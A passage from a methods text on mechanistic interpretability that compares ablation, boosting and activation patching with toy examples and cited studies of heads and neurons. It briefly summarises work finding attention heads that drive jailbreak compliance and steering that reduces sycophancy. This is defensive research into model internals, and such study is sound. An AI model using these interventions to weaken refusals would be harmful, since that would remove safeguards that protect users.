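A dose-response curve plots the score against the strength of the boost. With scaling, the curve should pass through the model's ordinary score at α = 1. If the component supports the behaviour, the score should be lower than this when α < 1 and higher when α > 1.

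A smooth rise across several strengths is better evidence than a change at one high strength, because weak interventions leave the model close to its ordinary state. The slope near α = 1 reflects how later layers use the component on normal inputs, whereas a change that appears only at α = 10 may come from the shrinkage just described or from a state unlike any the model reaches by itself. Testing several strengths also provides more opportunities to disprove the claim, and reporting the whole curve prevents a researcher from presenting only the strength that worked best.

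In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) searched LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which writes captions for images, for heads that specialise in colours, sentiments or quantities. For each concept, they listed related words and took their unembedding vectors. They then ranked the heads by how much of the variation in each head's output a few of these vectors could reconstruct. When they multiplied the output of the top 32 colour heads by factors from 2 to 8, colour words became steadily more frequent. Caption quality, measured as agreement with captions written by people, fell by at most 12% for factors up to 5, so they used 5 in the main tests.

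They also inverted the heads with α = −1. This is a stronger intervention than ablation because it subtracts each head's contribution twice, while ablation subtracts it only once. The table shows the results for 32 heads, about 3% of the total, with the unaltered model set to 1.

| Concept | Concept words, inverted | Concept words, boosted | Concept words, random heads boosted | Caption quality, boosted | Caption quality, random heads boosted |
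|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.14 | 2.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Sentiments | 0.03 | 4.57 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Quantity | 0.09 | 1.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The random heads came from the same layers, and the figures are medians over ten random sets. Boosting them barely changed the number of concept words but lowered caption quality somewhat, so part of the quality loss under the targeted boost comes from boosting any 32 heads that strongly. Boosting just eight targeted heads, under 1% of the total, still raised the number of colour words by half and quadrupled the number of sentiment words.

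This study scores captions by counting words, which limits what boosting the heads can show. Boosting 16 quantity heads changed the caption "Two women walking dogs on leashes" to "Three people walking two dogs on leashes". The new caption has more number words, but the captions disagree about how many people there are, so at most one can be right. The heads promote number words, but there is no evidence here that they count the people or dogs in the image.

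Loss of fluency is a warning sign because damaging a model can raise or lower a score. Basile and colleagues also tried a cruder selection method that picks the heads giving concept words the highest average logits. Boosting 32 quantity heads chosen this way cut quantity words to a third of their usual number. Caption quality also fell to 54% of normal, so the model had probably stopped writing proper captions. Without the caption quality measure, the heads would have seemed to suppress quantity words.

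Saturation, where a stronger boost no longer raises the score, is harder to interpret. The score may have reached its maximum, or the boost may already dominate the residual stream. A reversal, where a stronger boost lowers the score, is more worrying because it shows that the boost has begun to do something else. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) steered heads in three models at ten strengths and found that success rose with strength, levelled off and then dropped. They counted a reply as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency, so incoherent replies counted as failures.

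Changing the strength of an intervention can change which behaviour it produces. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. A result at one strength therefore need not hold at another, and the effects of two boosts may not be additive. Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, however, so his results don't show that ordinary neurons do the same.

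A smooth curve isn't conclusive either. Other contributions shrink smoothly as the intervention gets stronger, so even an irrelevant intervention can produce a smooth curve. The control therefore needs to be measured over the same range of strengths.

### Studies that boost and remove

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report close agreement between ablation and enhancement tests. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to respond to everyday events in one of six emotions and computed a direction in the residual stream for each emotion. They ranked neurons by activation multiplied by how closely the neuron's write vector aligned with the emotion's direction. They ranked heads by how much zeroing each one reduced the residual stream's component along that direction.

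The removal test kept the instruction to respond in an emotion and zeroed the top neurons in every layer at the last token of the prompt. The emotion score fell sharply with two to four neurons per layer and then levelled off, even at 128 per layer. The enhancement test dropped the instruction and raised each selected neuron's activation by the average amount it had differed under that emotion. This amount is realistic because it comes from the model's own activity. The score rose steeply and then levelled off. Attention heads showed the same pattern, and random sets of the same size had a negligible effect.

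These curves vary the number of components at a fixed strength, so they show how concentrated the effect is but not how it grows with strength. The score is also partly circular, because it measures the stream's component along the emotion direction, and the chosen neurons are those whose write vectors point that way. Raising their activations increases the score almost by definition, even if the model's writing doesn't change. The random sets contained the same number of neurons as the chosen ones, but a random neuron's activation probably differs much less between emotions, so its push was probably weaker.

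The model's written replies are stronger evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues boosted a set of about 560 neurons and heads spread over all 28 layers, again without any instruction about emotion. The intended emotion appeared in 99.65% of replies, compared with 91.22% when the researchers added the emotion direction directly to the stream. For surprise, the figures were 100% and 67.71%. They used random sets to check the internal score, while for the text they compared the boost with prompting and steering. It would have been useful to test the text with an equally boosted random set as well.

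Removing heads and boosting them don't always identify the same heads as important. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wanted to steer long answers, for example from prose to verse, where no single word marks the behaviour. They ran the model on "Talk in prose. What is time?" and replaced one head's output with the output it would have had if the prompt had said "verse" instead of "prose". They measured how much this raised the log-probability of a whole answer in verse relative to one in prose. Heads with a large effect mediate the difference, in the sense used in the first section. The researchers boosted the top-ranked heads and compared this way of choosing heads with others.

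| How they chose the heads | Average steering success |
|---|---|
| Output copied from the contrasting prompt | 0.40 |
| A faster linear approximation of the same test | 0.40 |
| Probes trained to detect the behaviour in a head's output | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.27 |
| Zero ablation | 0.26 |

Boosting the heads that zero ablation ranked highly worked no better than boosting heads picked at random, possibly because zero ablation also finds heads that any fluent answer needs, in prose or verse. The table averages results over three tasks, three steering methods and 120 combinations of strength and number of heads. In some of these combinations the researchers steered every head in the model, so the choice of heads made no difference. The table therefore understates how much that choice matters when only a few heads are steered.

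One task was to make a model less sycophantic, meaning more willing to criticise work that the user loves. On the researchers' own prompts, boosting a random 3% of heads succeeded every time, so a perfect score for carefully chosen heads would not have been evidence that those heads were special. The researchers randomised only which heads they boosted. Each random head still received a vector computed from the difference between the two kinds of prompt, so the boost carried relevant information whichever heads received it. On sycophancy prompts from another dataset, the success rate with the best settings fell to between 10% and 30%.

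A third study, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), found clearer effects from removing heads than from scaling them. The paper mainly investigates how to train models to behave the same when only a prompt's framing changes, but one experiment looked for heads that make a model comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. Zeroing the top-ranked heads clearly reduced compliance with harmful requests and left behaviour on harmless ones near normal. Multiplying head outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects, even for heads that the zeroing test had marked as important.

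If the model responded linearly, halving a head's output would have half the effect of removing it, and multiplying the output by 1.5 would have the same size of effect as halving it, in the opposite direction. But compliance is a yes-or-no outcome, so moderate changes in the logits may rarely change whether the model complies. Later layers may also compensate for a moderate change but not for complete removal. Zeroing the head may itself disrupt later layers, although the model's normal behaviour on harmless requests is evidence against widespread damage. Logit-based scores at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would help to distinguish these explanations. In the published results, premise 1 holds for these heads but premise 2 doesn't.

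### A push on every neuron in a model

A strong push on a single neuron can easily produce a striking result. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from October 2026, tested this in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, by asking it "Who are you?" while pushing one MLP neuron. The test covered all 442,368 neurons, each pushed once along its write vector and once against it. The unpushed model introduces itself as Qwen, a large language model, but with neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, it replied "I am a smallpox virus." In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the pushed model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

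The creators set the strength by the length of the residual stream, not by the neuron's usual activity. They started at 1.25 times the stream's typical length at that layer. If the reply was incoherent, they tried 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. These pushes are very large. If a write vector has length 1 and the stream has length 100, the first push equals adding 125 to the neuron's activation, even if ordinary text never drives it above 5. Wang, Zhang and colleagues steered with a strength of "8", but their unit was much smaller, so each push was about 14% of the stream's length, repeated in ten layers.

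The project took 1,891,603 replies, an average of more than one retry per push. Since no push had more than three retries, at least 38% of pushes must have produced an incoherent reply at full strength. The procedure therefore tends to select replies from just below the point where the model breaks down. It also gives one result per neuron and direction instead of a curve, so it can't show whether a new identity emerges gradually.

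A researcher who had tested only neuron 271, or only a neuron whose push made the model claim to be a person, might well have announced an "identity neuron", as others have named "knowledge neurons" and "hallucination neurons". The full survey undermines that claim, because at least 17,110 different neurons can give the model a new identity when pushed. This minimum assumes that every such neuron does so in both directions. Someone who tried 50 of the pushes at random would have an 86% chance of finding at least one that produces a new identity.

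The question may explain much of the effect, because "Who are you?" calls for an answer of the form "I am …". A neuron that promotes words about smallpox could therefore make the model call itself a smallpox virus without having any role in how the model represents itself. At a strength of 1.25, the push also shrinks the rest of the stream to about 62% of its size, including whatever normally leads the model to answer "Qwen". The site lists its reliance on one prompt as a limitation, since a neuron may act differently on others.

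It also reports that under strong pushes, about a third of replies change when only the other prompts in the batch differ. Batching alters only tiny rounding errors, so many of these replies must depend on near-ties between possible next words. Clear cases are more stable. When 580 clear personas were rerun in three batch layouts, 536 (92%) reproduced, though that rate may not apply to less clear ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, assigned all the labels, and no human has checked them.

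The site's description of its method doesn't mention pushes in random directions, a control needed to support the claim of an "identity neuron". This control would add a random vector of the same length to the same layer, with the same retry rule and the same judge. If random vectors also gave a new identity about 4% of the time, the effect would reflect how fragile the usual answer is under any large push. If they almost never did, write vectors would have some special influence, though thousands of neurons would still share it. Telling these cases apart takes many random pushes, because even 100 with no new identities would be compatible with a true rate of 3%. Gautam and colleagues used a similar control in another experiment, comparing the directions produced by training with a random direction of the same average length.

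A matched random push controls for the size of the disturbance, and a dose-response curve can then make the comparison more precise. A neuron with a real role in the model's identity should change the answer at much lower doses than random vectors or other neurons in its layer do, ideally at activations it reaches on ordinary text. It also helps to predict the new identity before the push, because thousands of neurons can give Qwen3-8B some new identity, but far fewer will give it the predicted one.

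## What removal and boosting each prove

Removing a component tests whether a behaviour depends on it, and boosting it tests whether the behaviour changes when the component is more active. A claim of mediation is about what the component does when nobody intervenes, so these three properties need separate names.

- A set of components is *necessary* if removing it weakens the behaviour.
- It is *sufficient* if it produces the behaviour when a researcher removes everything else, or copies its activity into a run that lacks the behaviour.
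- It is in *actual use* if, in ordinary runs, its output differs between inputs that call for the behaviour and inputs that don't, and this difference reaches the score.

Necessity, sufficiency and use are three different properties. Suppose a score is the larger of two signals, which are 4 and 3.9 when the behaviour occurs. The model uses the signal of 4, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.1. The signal of 3.9 is almost sufficient, but it is neither necessary nor in use. If the model instead needs both signals to score at all, each is necessary and in use but neither is sufficient. A component whose constant output later layers rely on, as in the first section, is necessary but neither sufficient nor in use.

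### Four toy cases

In each case below, a cue in the prompt calls for the behaviour. Before any intervention, the score is 4 with the cue and 0 without it. A true mediator, which supplies the score, is included for comparison.

- **Backup pair.** The score is the larger of a and b, which both equal 4 with the cue and 0 without it. The researcher tests a.
- **Bottleneck.** The score is c × t. The task's own signal t is 4 with the cue and 0 without it, while c is 1 on every input and multiplies the score of every other task too.
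- **Idle component.** The score is t + d, where d is 0 on every ordinary input.
- **Opponent.** The score is t − e. With the cue, t is 6 and e is 2, and without it both are 0.

The table gives the score with the cue after each intervention.

| Component tested | Set to 0 | Doubled | Raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mediator | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| One of a backup pair | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Bottleneck | 0 | 8 | 8 |
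| Idle component | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Opponent | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Ablation and boosting together identify the opponent, because removing it strengthens the behaviour and boosting it weakens the behaviour. They can't distinguish the bottleneck from the true mediator, since zeroing either one abolishes the behaviour and doubling either one doubles it. Adding 1 to the bottleneck has a bigger effect than adding 1 to the mediator, but real activations have no common unit, so the two effects can't be compared this way in a real model. Mean ablation would distinguish the two, because replacing the bottleneck's value c with its average of 1 changes nothing.

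A researcher who boosts by adding can also confuse the backup with the idle component. Both give 4 after removal and 5 after the boost, although the backup carries the cue in every ordinary run and the idle component never does anything. Doubling distinguishes them because a component at zero stays at zero, but real neurons are rarely at exactly zero, and a large enough factor can make a nearly idle one look important. A researcher who applied premises 1 and 2 strictly would accept the bottleneck and reject half of the mechanism that carries the cue.

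### Copying activity from one run to another

Copying tests don't require choosing a boost strength, because they insert a value the model produced on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two directions. "Denoising" copies a component's activity from a run with the behaviour into a run without it, and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. "Noising" copies from the run without the behaviour into the run with it, and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Noising between closely matched prompts is the same as counterfactual ablation.

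For the toy cases, the results are as follows. The last column is the keep-only test, which zeroes everything except the component.

| Component tested | Denoising (ordinary score 0) | Noising (ordinary score 4) | Kept alone, with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mediator | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| One of a backup pair | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bottleneck | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Idle component | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Opponent | −2 | 6 | −2 |

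The idle component now has no effect in either direction, because its activity is the same in both runs. Denoising and zero ablation together separate all five cases. A different kind of bottleneck that passes on the content of the whole sentence would still look like the true mediator. It would mediate this behaviour, but also nearly every other one, and only premise 4 can rule out this possibility.

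A copying test finds different components depending on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda start from "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the sentence identifies components that track the language. Components that respond identically to both prompts don't show up, even if the model depends on them heavily.

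Denoising can also mislead when the score is a logit difference. For example, if swapping the roles of Mary and John in a sentence changes the difference from 3.56 to −3.56, a patch that only removes the model's preference between the names raises it to 0, which looks like half of a full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the scores of the individual answers.

### Why the two directions disagree

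Suppose a component C reads from A and B, and each of the three is 1 in the run with the behaviour and 0 in the run without it. In an AND-like arrangement, C is 1 only if both inputs are 1, whereas in an OR-like arrangement, C is 1 if at least one input is.

| Arrangement | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0, because B is still 0 | C falls to 0 |
| C = A OR B | C rises to 1 | C stays at 1, because B is still 1 |

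Noising one component at a time identifies all three parts of the AND arrangement, while denoising one at a time identifies only C. In the OR arrangement, denoising identifies all three parts and noising identifies only C. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that both arrangements occur in real transformers. A later head that depends on an earlier one resembles an AND, and a head with a backup resembles an OR.

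Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". If the other prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its copied activation already reflects the earlier steps. So when denoising a late component restores a behaviour, the result shows little about how much earlier computation produced that activation. They describe the components that denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit.

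*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running tests in both directions and combining the results to recover AND and OR arrangements completely. Most studies of single components still report only one direction.

### Necessity and recovery for the same heads

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) reports both measurements for the same sets of heads in Qwen3-14B. Saha Roy gave the model hospital discharge summaries and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, and each character is a single token. The first letter selects a broad clinical area, or "chapter". Saha Roy calls the choice of a later character a contrastive decision when it distinguishes the code from a similar one that appeared earlier in the model's reasoning.

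The score is the model's margin for the token it wrote over all competing tokens. To measure necessity, Saha Roy replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over the note (mean ablation) and recorded the share of the margin that disappeared. To measure sufficiency, Saha Roy copied the heads' outputs into another patient's note, at a point where the model had made a different choice, and recorded the share of the original decision that returned. In this "knock-in" test, a value of 1 means the set did as well as all 1,600 heads. The ranking subtracts each head's importance at places where the model makes no decision, to discount heads that matter everywhere.

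| Heads | Chapter: lost on removal | Chapter: restored by copying | Contrastive: lost on removal | Contrastive: restored by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Top 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Top 40 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Random 40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Bottom 40 | 0.89 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.63 |

A loss above 1 means that the model now scores another token higher. In both tests, sets of eight or more top-ranked heads have large effects, and random sets have almost none. The top three contrastive heads look more like parts of an AND arrangement, since removing them reduces the margin by a quarter but copying them restores almost none of it.

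The bottom 40 heads for the chapter decision behave like the toy bottleneck, but in a real model. Removing them cuts the margin by 89%, but copying them into another note pushes the model further from the original choice. Saha Roy attributes the loss to heads that have large effects on everything. Ablation alone would have made this set look important for choosing a chapter.

One contrastive head also provides some evidence about actual use. In ordinary runs, it attends to earlier mentions of the similar code. Blocking its attention to those mentions removed its whole effect on the decision, while blocking its attention to other, matched positions removed none of it.

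Another experiment found heads that mattered much more when Saha Roy forced an early answer than when the model answered normally. For 36% of chapter choices, the model could name the right chapter when forced, a median of seven tokens before it wrote the letter. Removing 16 heads over the preceding stretch of reasoning pushed the forced answer's margin below zero. With the original reasoning left in place, the margin of the letter the model actually wrote fell by only 0.23 times as much.

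The heads in this study explain the model's coding decisions, whether or not those decisions were right. Most were probably poor, since the model scored only 0.168 against the human coders on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

### Keeping only the proposed set

Copying a set into another run leaves the rest of the model working. The keep-only test is stricter because it replaces everything outside the set. Researchers judge the result by three criteria that Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced with their circuit for the Mary and John sentences. F(C) is the score when only the set C remains intact, and F(M) is the score of the whole model M.

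- C is *faithful* if F(C) is close to F(M).
- C is *complete* if the two stay close after the same removals, so that F(C without K) is close to F(M without K) for every subset K of C.
- C is *minimal* if it has no idle members. For each member v, there must be some subset K of the others such that, once K is gone, removing v as well changes the score of C substantially.

The backup pair shows why completeness is a separate requirement from faithfulness. The set {a} is faithful because keeping a alone gives the full score of 4. But it is incomplete, because removing a lowers the set's score to 0 and leaves the whole model's score at 4. The set {a, b} is faithful and complete. It is also minimal, even though removing a alone changes nothing, because removing a after b lowers the score from 4 to 0.

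Researchers can't try every subset of a large set, so they test completeness on samples. Many don't claim minimality, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, who also describe an unsolved problem with faithfulness. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the score and another component subtracts 4. A set with only one of those heads scores 4, the same as the whole model, even though it omits the other two components. A low Kullback-Leibler divergence is harder to achieve by accident, but it also reflects changes unrelated to the task.

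The value that replaces the rest of the model can decide the result. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the design of GPT-2 small and listed the units that contribute most to each predicted token. (A unit here is one MLP neuron or a single entry of a head's output, which makes 46,080 in all.)

| Replacement value | Prediction changes when the listed units go | Prediction survives when only they stay |
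|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

Changing the replacement barely affects the necessity result, but it cuts keep-only success from 33% to 3%. Oskin explains that most of what this model writes at a position pushes away from the predicted token, and that these opposing contributions are typically twenty times the net total. Zeroing everything outside the list removes them, so the predicted token can score higher than it does in the intact model. Keep-only success with zeros may therefore reflect the removal of opposing contributions more than the strength of the components on the list.

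Oskin then searched for smaller sets that do reproduce the prediction, adding back units that supplied input a member of the set lacked and removing units the set didn't need. The median set had 8 units. It took 53 units to account for 90% of the net contribution to the token, and removing the top 13 was typically enough to change the prediction. Eight random units never reproduced the prediction in 115 cases, and the eight largest contributors did so in only 7%.

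This search also used zeros, so the same worry applies. To check this, Oskin replaced the zeros with an estimate of what each layer routinely passes on, and a simpler search found sets of about the same size as with zeros (18 units versus 16). The sets are sufficient at only one token position, because the model processes the rest of the sentence normally. The search is also given the target answer in advance. It shows that a small sufficient set exists, but not that the model relies on it.

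### Many sets can suffice

When Oskin started the search from random units, it succeeded almost as often but usually ended with a different set. Two sets found for the same prediction had no units in common a fifth of the time. Finding one sufficient set is therefore poor evidence that only those units can produce the behaviour.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found something similar for attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which can weaken the head but not boost it. They trained the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task, keeping the model's own weights fixed. Moving the gate of a head that doesn't matter wouldn't improve the predictions, so they continued training twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them.

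| Class of head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | No change |

Ablation results in four Llama 3 models broadly matched these expectations. On syntax and common-sense questions, roughly a quarter of heads were facilitating in a typical run and over 60% were irrelevant. On mathematics, about half were facilitating.

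The classes varied widely across ten runs with different random seeds. On syntax questions in the 3-billion-parameter base model, 67.9% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.5% were in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sparse sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The backup pair behaves this way, because once a run settles on keeping a, the gate on b makes no difference. Noise in training the gates may also cause some of the variation. The classes were more consistent on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads, depending on the model, were facilitating in every run.

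A head labelled "irrelevant" is therefore irrelevant only given the other heads that one run kept. When Nam and colleagues compared their gates with copying tests, they allowed for this by taking each head's highest facilitating score over 10 or 20 runs. Heads that mattered in the copying tests had much higher maximum scores than the rest.

### Changing a behaviour where the model doesn't produce it

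Boosting and copying rest on the assumption that if intervening on part of a model changes a behaviour, the model normally produces the behaviour there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, can recall. To locate a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, they added noise to the subject's name and then restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers. A larger rise in the probability of "Seattle" meant that those layers carried more information about the fact. They also used ROME, an editing method that alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

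The two measurements were almost unrelated, though they should agree if facts are best edited where the model stores them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the localisation result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a known fact and amplifying it. Success varied more in those tests, and the localisation result still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation.

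Hase and colleagues argue that localisation and editing answer different questions, so they don't conclude that the localisation was wrong. In their view, localisation shows where information is during an ordinary run, while editing shows where a change can override it. Successful editing therefore adds little support to a claim about location unless the same intervention fails elsewhere, and the same reasoning applies to successful boosting.

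Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate a mechanism with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first unit varies with x but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

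We can now copy activity from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the diagonal direction that mixes the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, so the copy adds 2 to each of the first two units. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the working unit hasn't changed. Copying the first two units whole would have given (5, 0, 1) and left the output at 1, so the false result comes from copying a direction that mixes units.

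In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues trained such a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for choosing between Mary and John. Copying activations along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% once they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output. Copying the whole layer's activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to argue that the layer had learned the task. They also showed that ROME edits in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL closely resemble these interventions, which would explain why editing works in layers that don't store the fact.

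Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the method for training such directions, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the diagnostic also rejects genuine directions. In the toy network, they remove the part of the third unit's direction that doesn't affect the output, and copying along the remainder then gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the result is 5 if the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as copying along a direction normally requires. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the false direction, so the toy network can't be used to show that the diagnostic works either.

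Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments on real models. The direction that moved the logit difference by 46.7% changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such a shift is large for one component, since three such components would change the answer. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may have captured nothing more general. The two groups also disagree about whether the effect is an "illusion". Wu and colleagues see it as a property of distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but consider this unlikely.

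Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine how researchers train the directions. If a state splits into perpendicular parts and the output responds roughly linearly, the effects of copying the parts add up to the effect of copying the whole. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, copying one trained direction of the final state moved the answer three times as far as copying all of it. Copying the rest of the state must therefore move the answer the opposite way, by about twice the whole effect. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects, so it favours such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

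They recommend using the effect of copying the whole state as the reference, because copying it requires no training. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues present as a success exceeds this reference, shifting the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

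## Choosing candidates and comparing them with controls

The tests so far start from a set S of heads or neurons that researchers already suspect are important. They usually find S by scoring every component and keeping those with the highest scores. Some component always ranks highest, even if none of them matters, so how researchers find S limits what a later test of S can prove.

### Four ways to find candidates

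The most direct way to find candidate components is to ablate or patch every component in turn. Heimersheim and Nanda call this exploratory patching. They recommend doing it with prompts that differ in one small detail, then checking the finished hypothesis on much more varied prompts. Testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 200 prompts takes 28,800 runs, which an ordinary computer can finish in a few minutes, but testing its 36,864 MLP neurons takes 7.4 million runs.

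Attribution patching is much cheaper. A single backward pass gives the slope of the score with respect to every activation at once, and the researcher multiplies each slope by the change that a patch would make:

estimated effect = slope × (a′ − a)

This estimate treats the score as a straight line, so it can be badly wrong where the score curves. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and puts a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) on the first. At z = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If a patch changes z to −6, the estimated drop in the weight is 0.03, but the real drop is 0.995. *AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons the estimate misses components. The attention can be saturated, as in this example, or a component's large positive and negative effects can nearly cancel.

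*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that, for connections between components, gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared gradient estimates with exact effects for 14 combinations of model and task. On the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the exact effects. For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, exact patching ranked one head in layer 4 seventh, while the gradient estimate ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would have missed it. Zhang and Wang also compute how fast the gradient changes, which they use to flag doubtful estimates. Correcting only the flagged estimates gave 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation.

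Another remedy is to measure a few components exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, sampled neurons from the whole ranking and shifted every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact measurements of the largest estimates. Calculating the shift from the largest estimates instead made the remaining estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Errors at the top of a ranking don't reliably predict errors lower down, so it is worth also patching some randomly chosen components from the discarded part.

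Researchers can also use attention patterns to choose which heads to test. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, gave Qwen2.5-7B lists such as "A red, B blue, C green, … B", where the right continuation is "blue". Erramilli ranked all 784 heads by how much more they attended to the right value than to the wrong ones, then chose eight by ablating only the top 32 on separate prompts. This is quick, but it leaves out heads that help without attending to the right value.

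The last method uses a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a verb's tense, from a model's activations. A sparse probe may read only a few neurons, and those neurons become the candidates. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found two problems with such rankings of neurons, which they define as entries of a layer's output vector. First, researchers often judged a ranking with the same probe that had produced it, so high accuracy may reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. In some cases, one probe did better with a deliberately reversed ranking than another did with its own best one. Second, the probes picked out neurons that carry the property whether or not the model uses them. A simpler method, which ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between the classes, did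 worse in the probing tests but was better at finding neurons whose alteration changed the model's predictions.

### Why the top of a ranking looks important

A measured effect is the true effect plus noise from the choice of prompts. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a behaviour, and that the noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest measured effect will average about 0.13, and the top five will average about 0.11. On new prompts, the same five heads will average zero. Under the same assumptions, the largest measured effect among the model's 36,864 MLP neurons will average about 0.21, because testing more components tends to produce larger false effects.

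Real differences between components reduce this problem but don't remove it. If noise accounts for half of the variance in the measured effects, and both the noise and the true effects follow a bell curve, the true effects of the top components are about half as large as the measured ones.

A cut-off doesn't help much either. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean. If the effects were normally distributed, about six or seven of 144 heads would pass by definition. In their experiments on the Mary and John task, every detected head belonged to the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already described, but a researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to check against.

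Researchers should choose components on one set of prompts, the discovery data, and measure their effect on another, the held-out data. Noise that led to a component's selection on the first set does not carry over to the second. The two sets should also differ in wording, because a head may respond only to one sentence template or a few names.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) kept the data for choosing heads unusually separate from the data for testing them. They studied Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. Early in training, these models prefer the repeated name in the Mary and John task, and the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time. To find heads that cause the error, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output on a selection set and kept the 21 of 144 heads whose replacement helped. They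 ranked these heads on a second set and froze the list. They computed the average outputs for mean ablation on a third set and measured the result on a fourth, which shared no names or templates with the third.

Replacing the frozen heads improved the logit difference in all four models tested, by 0.18 to 0.80. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole templates first and then prompts within each template. This generally widens the intervals, as it should, because prompts from the same template are not independent evidence.

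### Choosing a score

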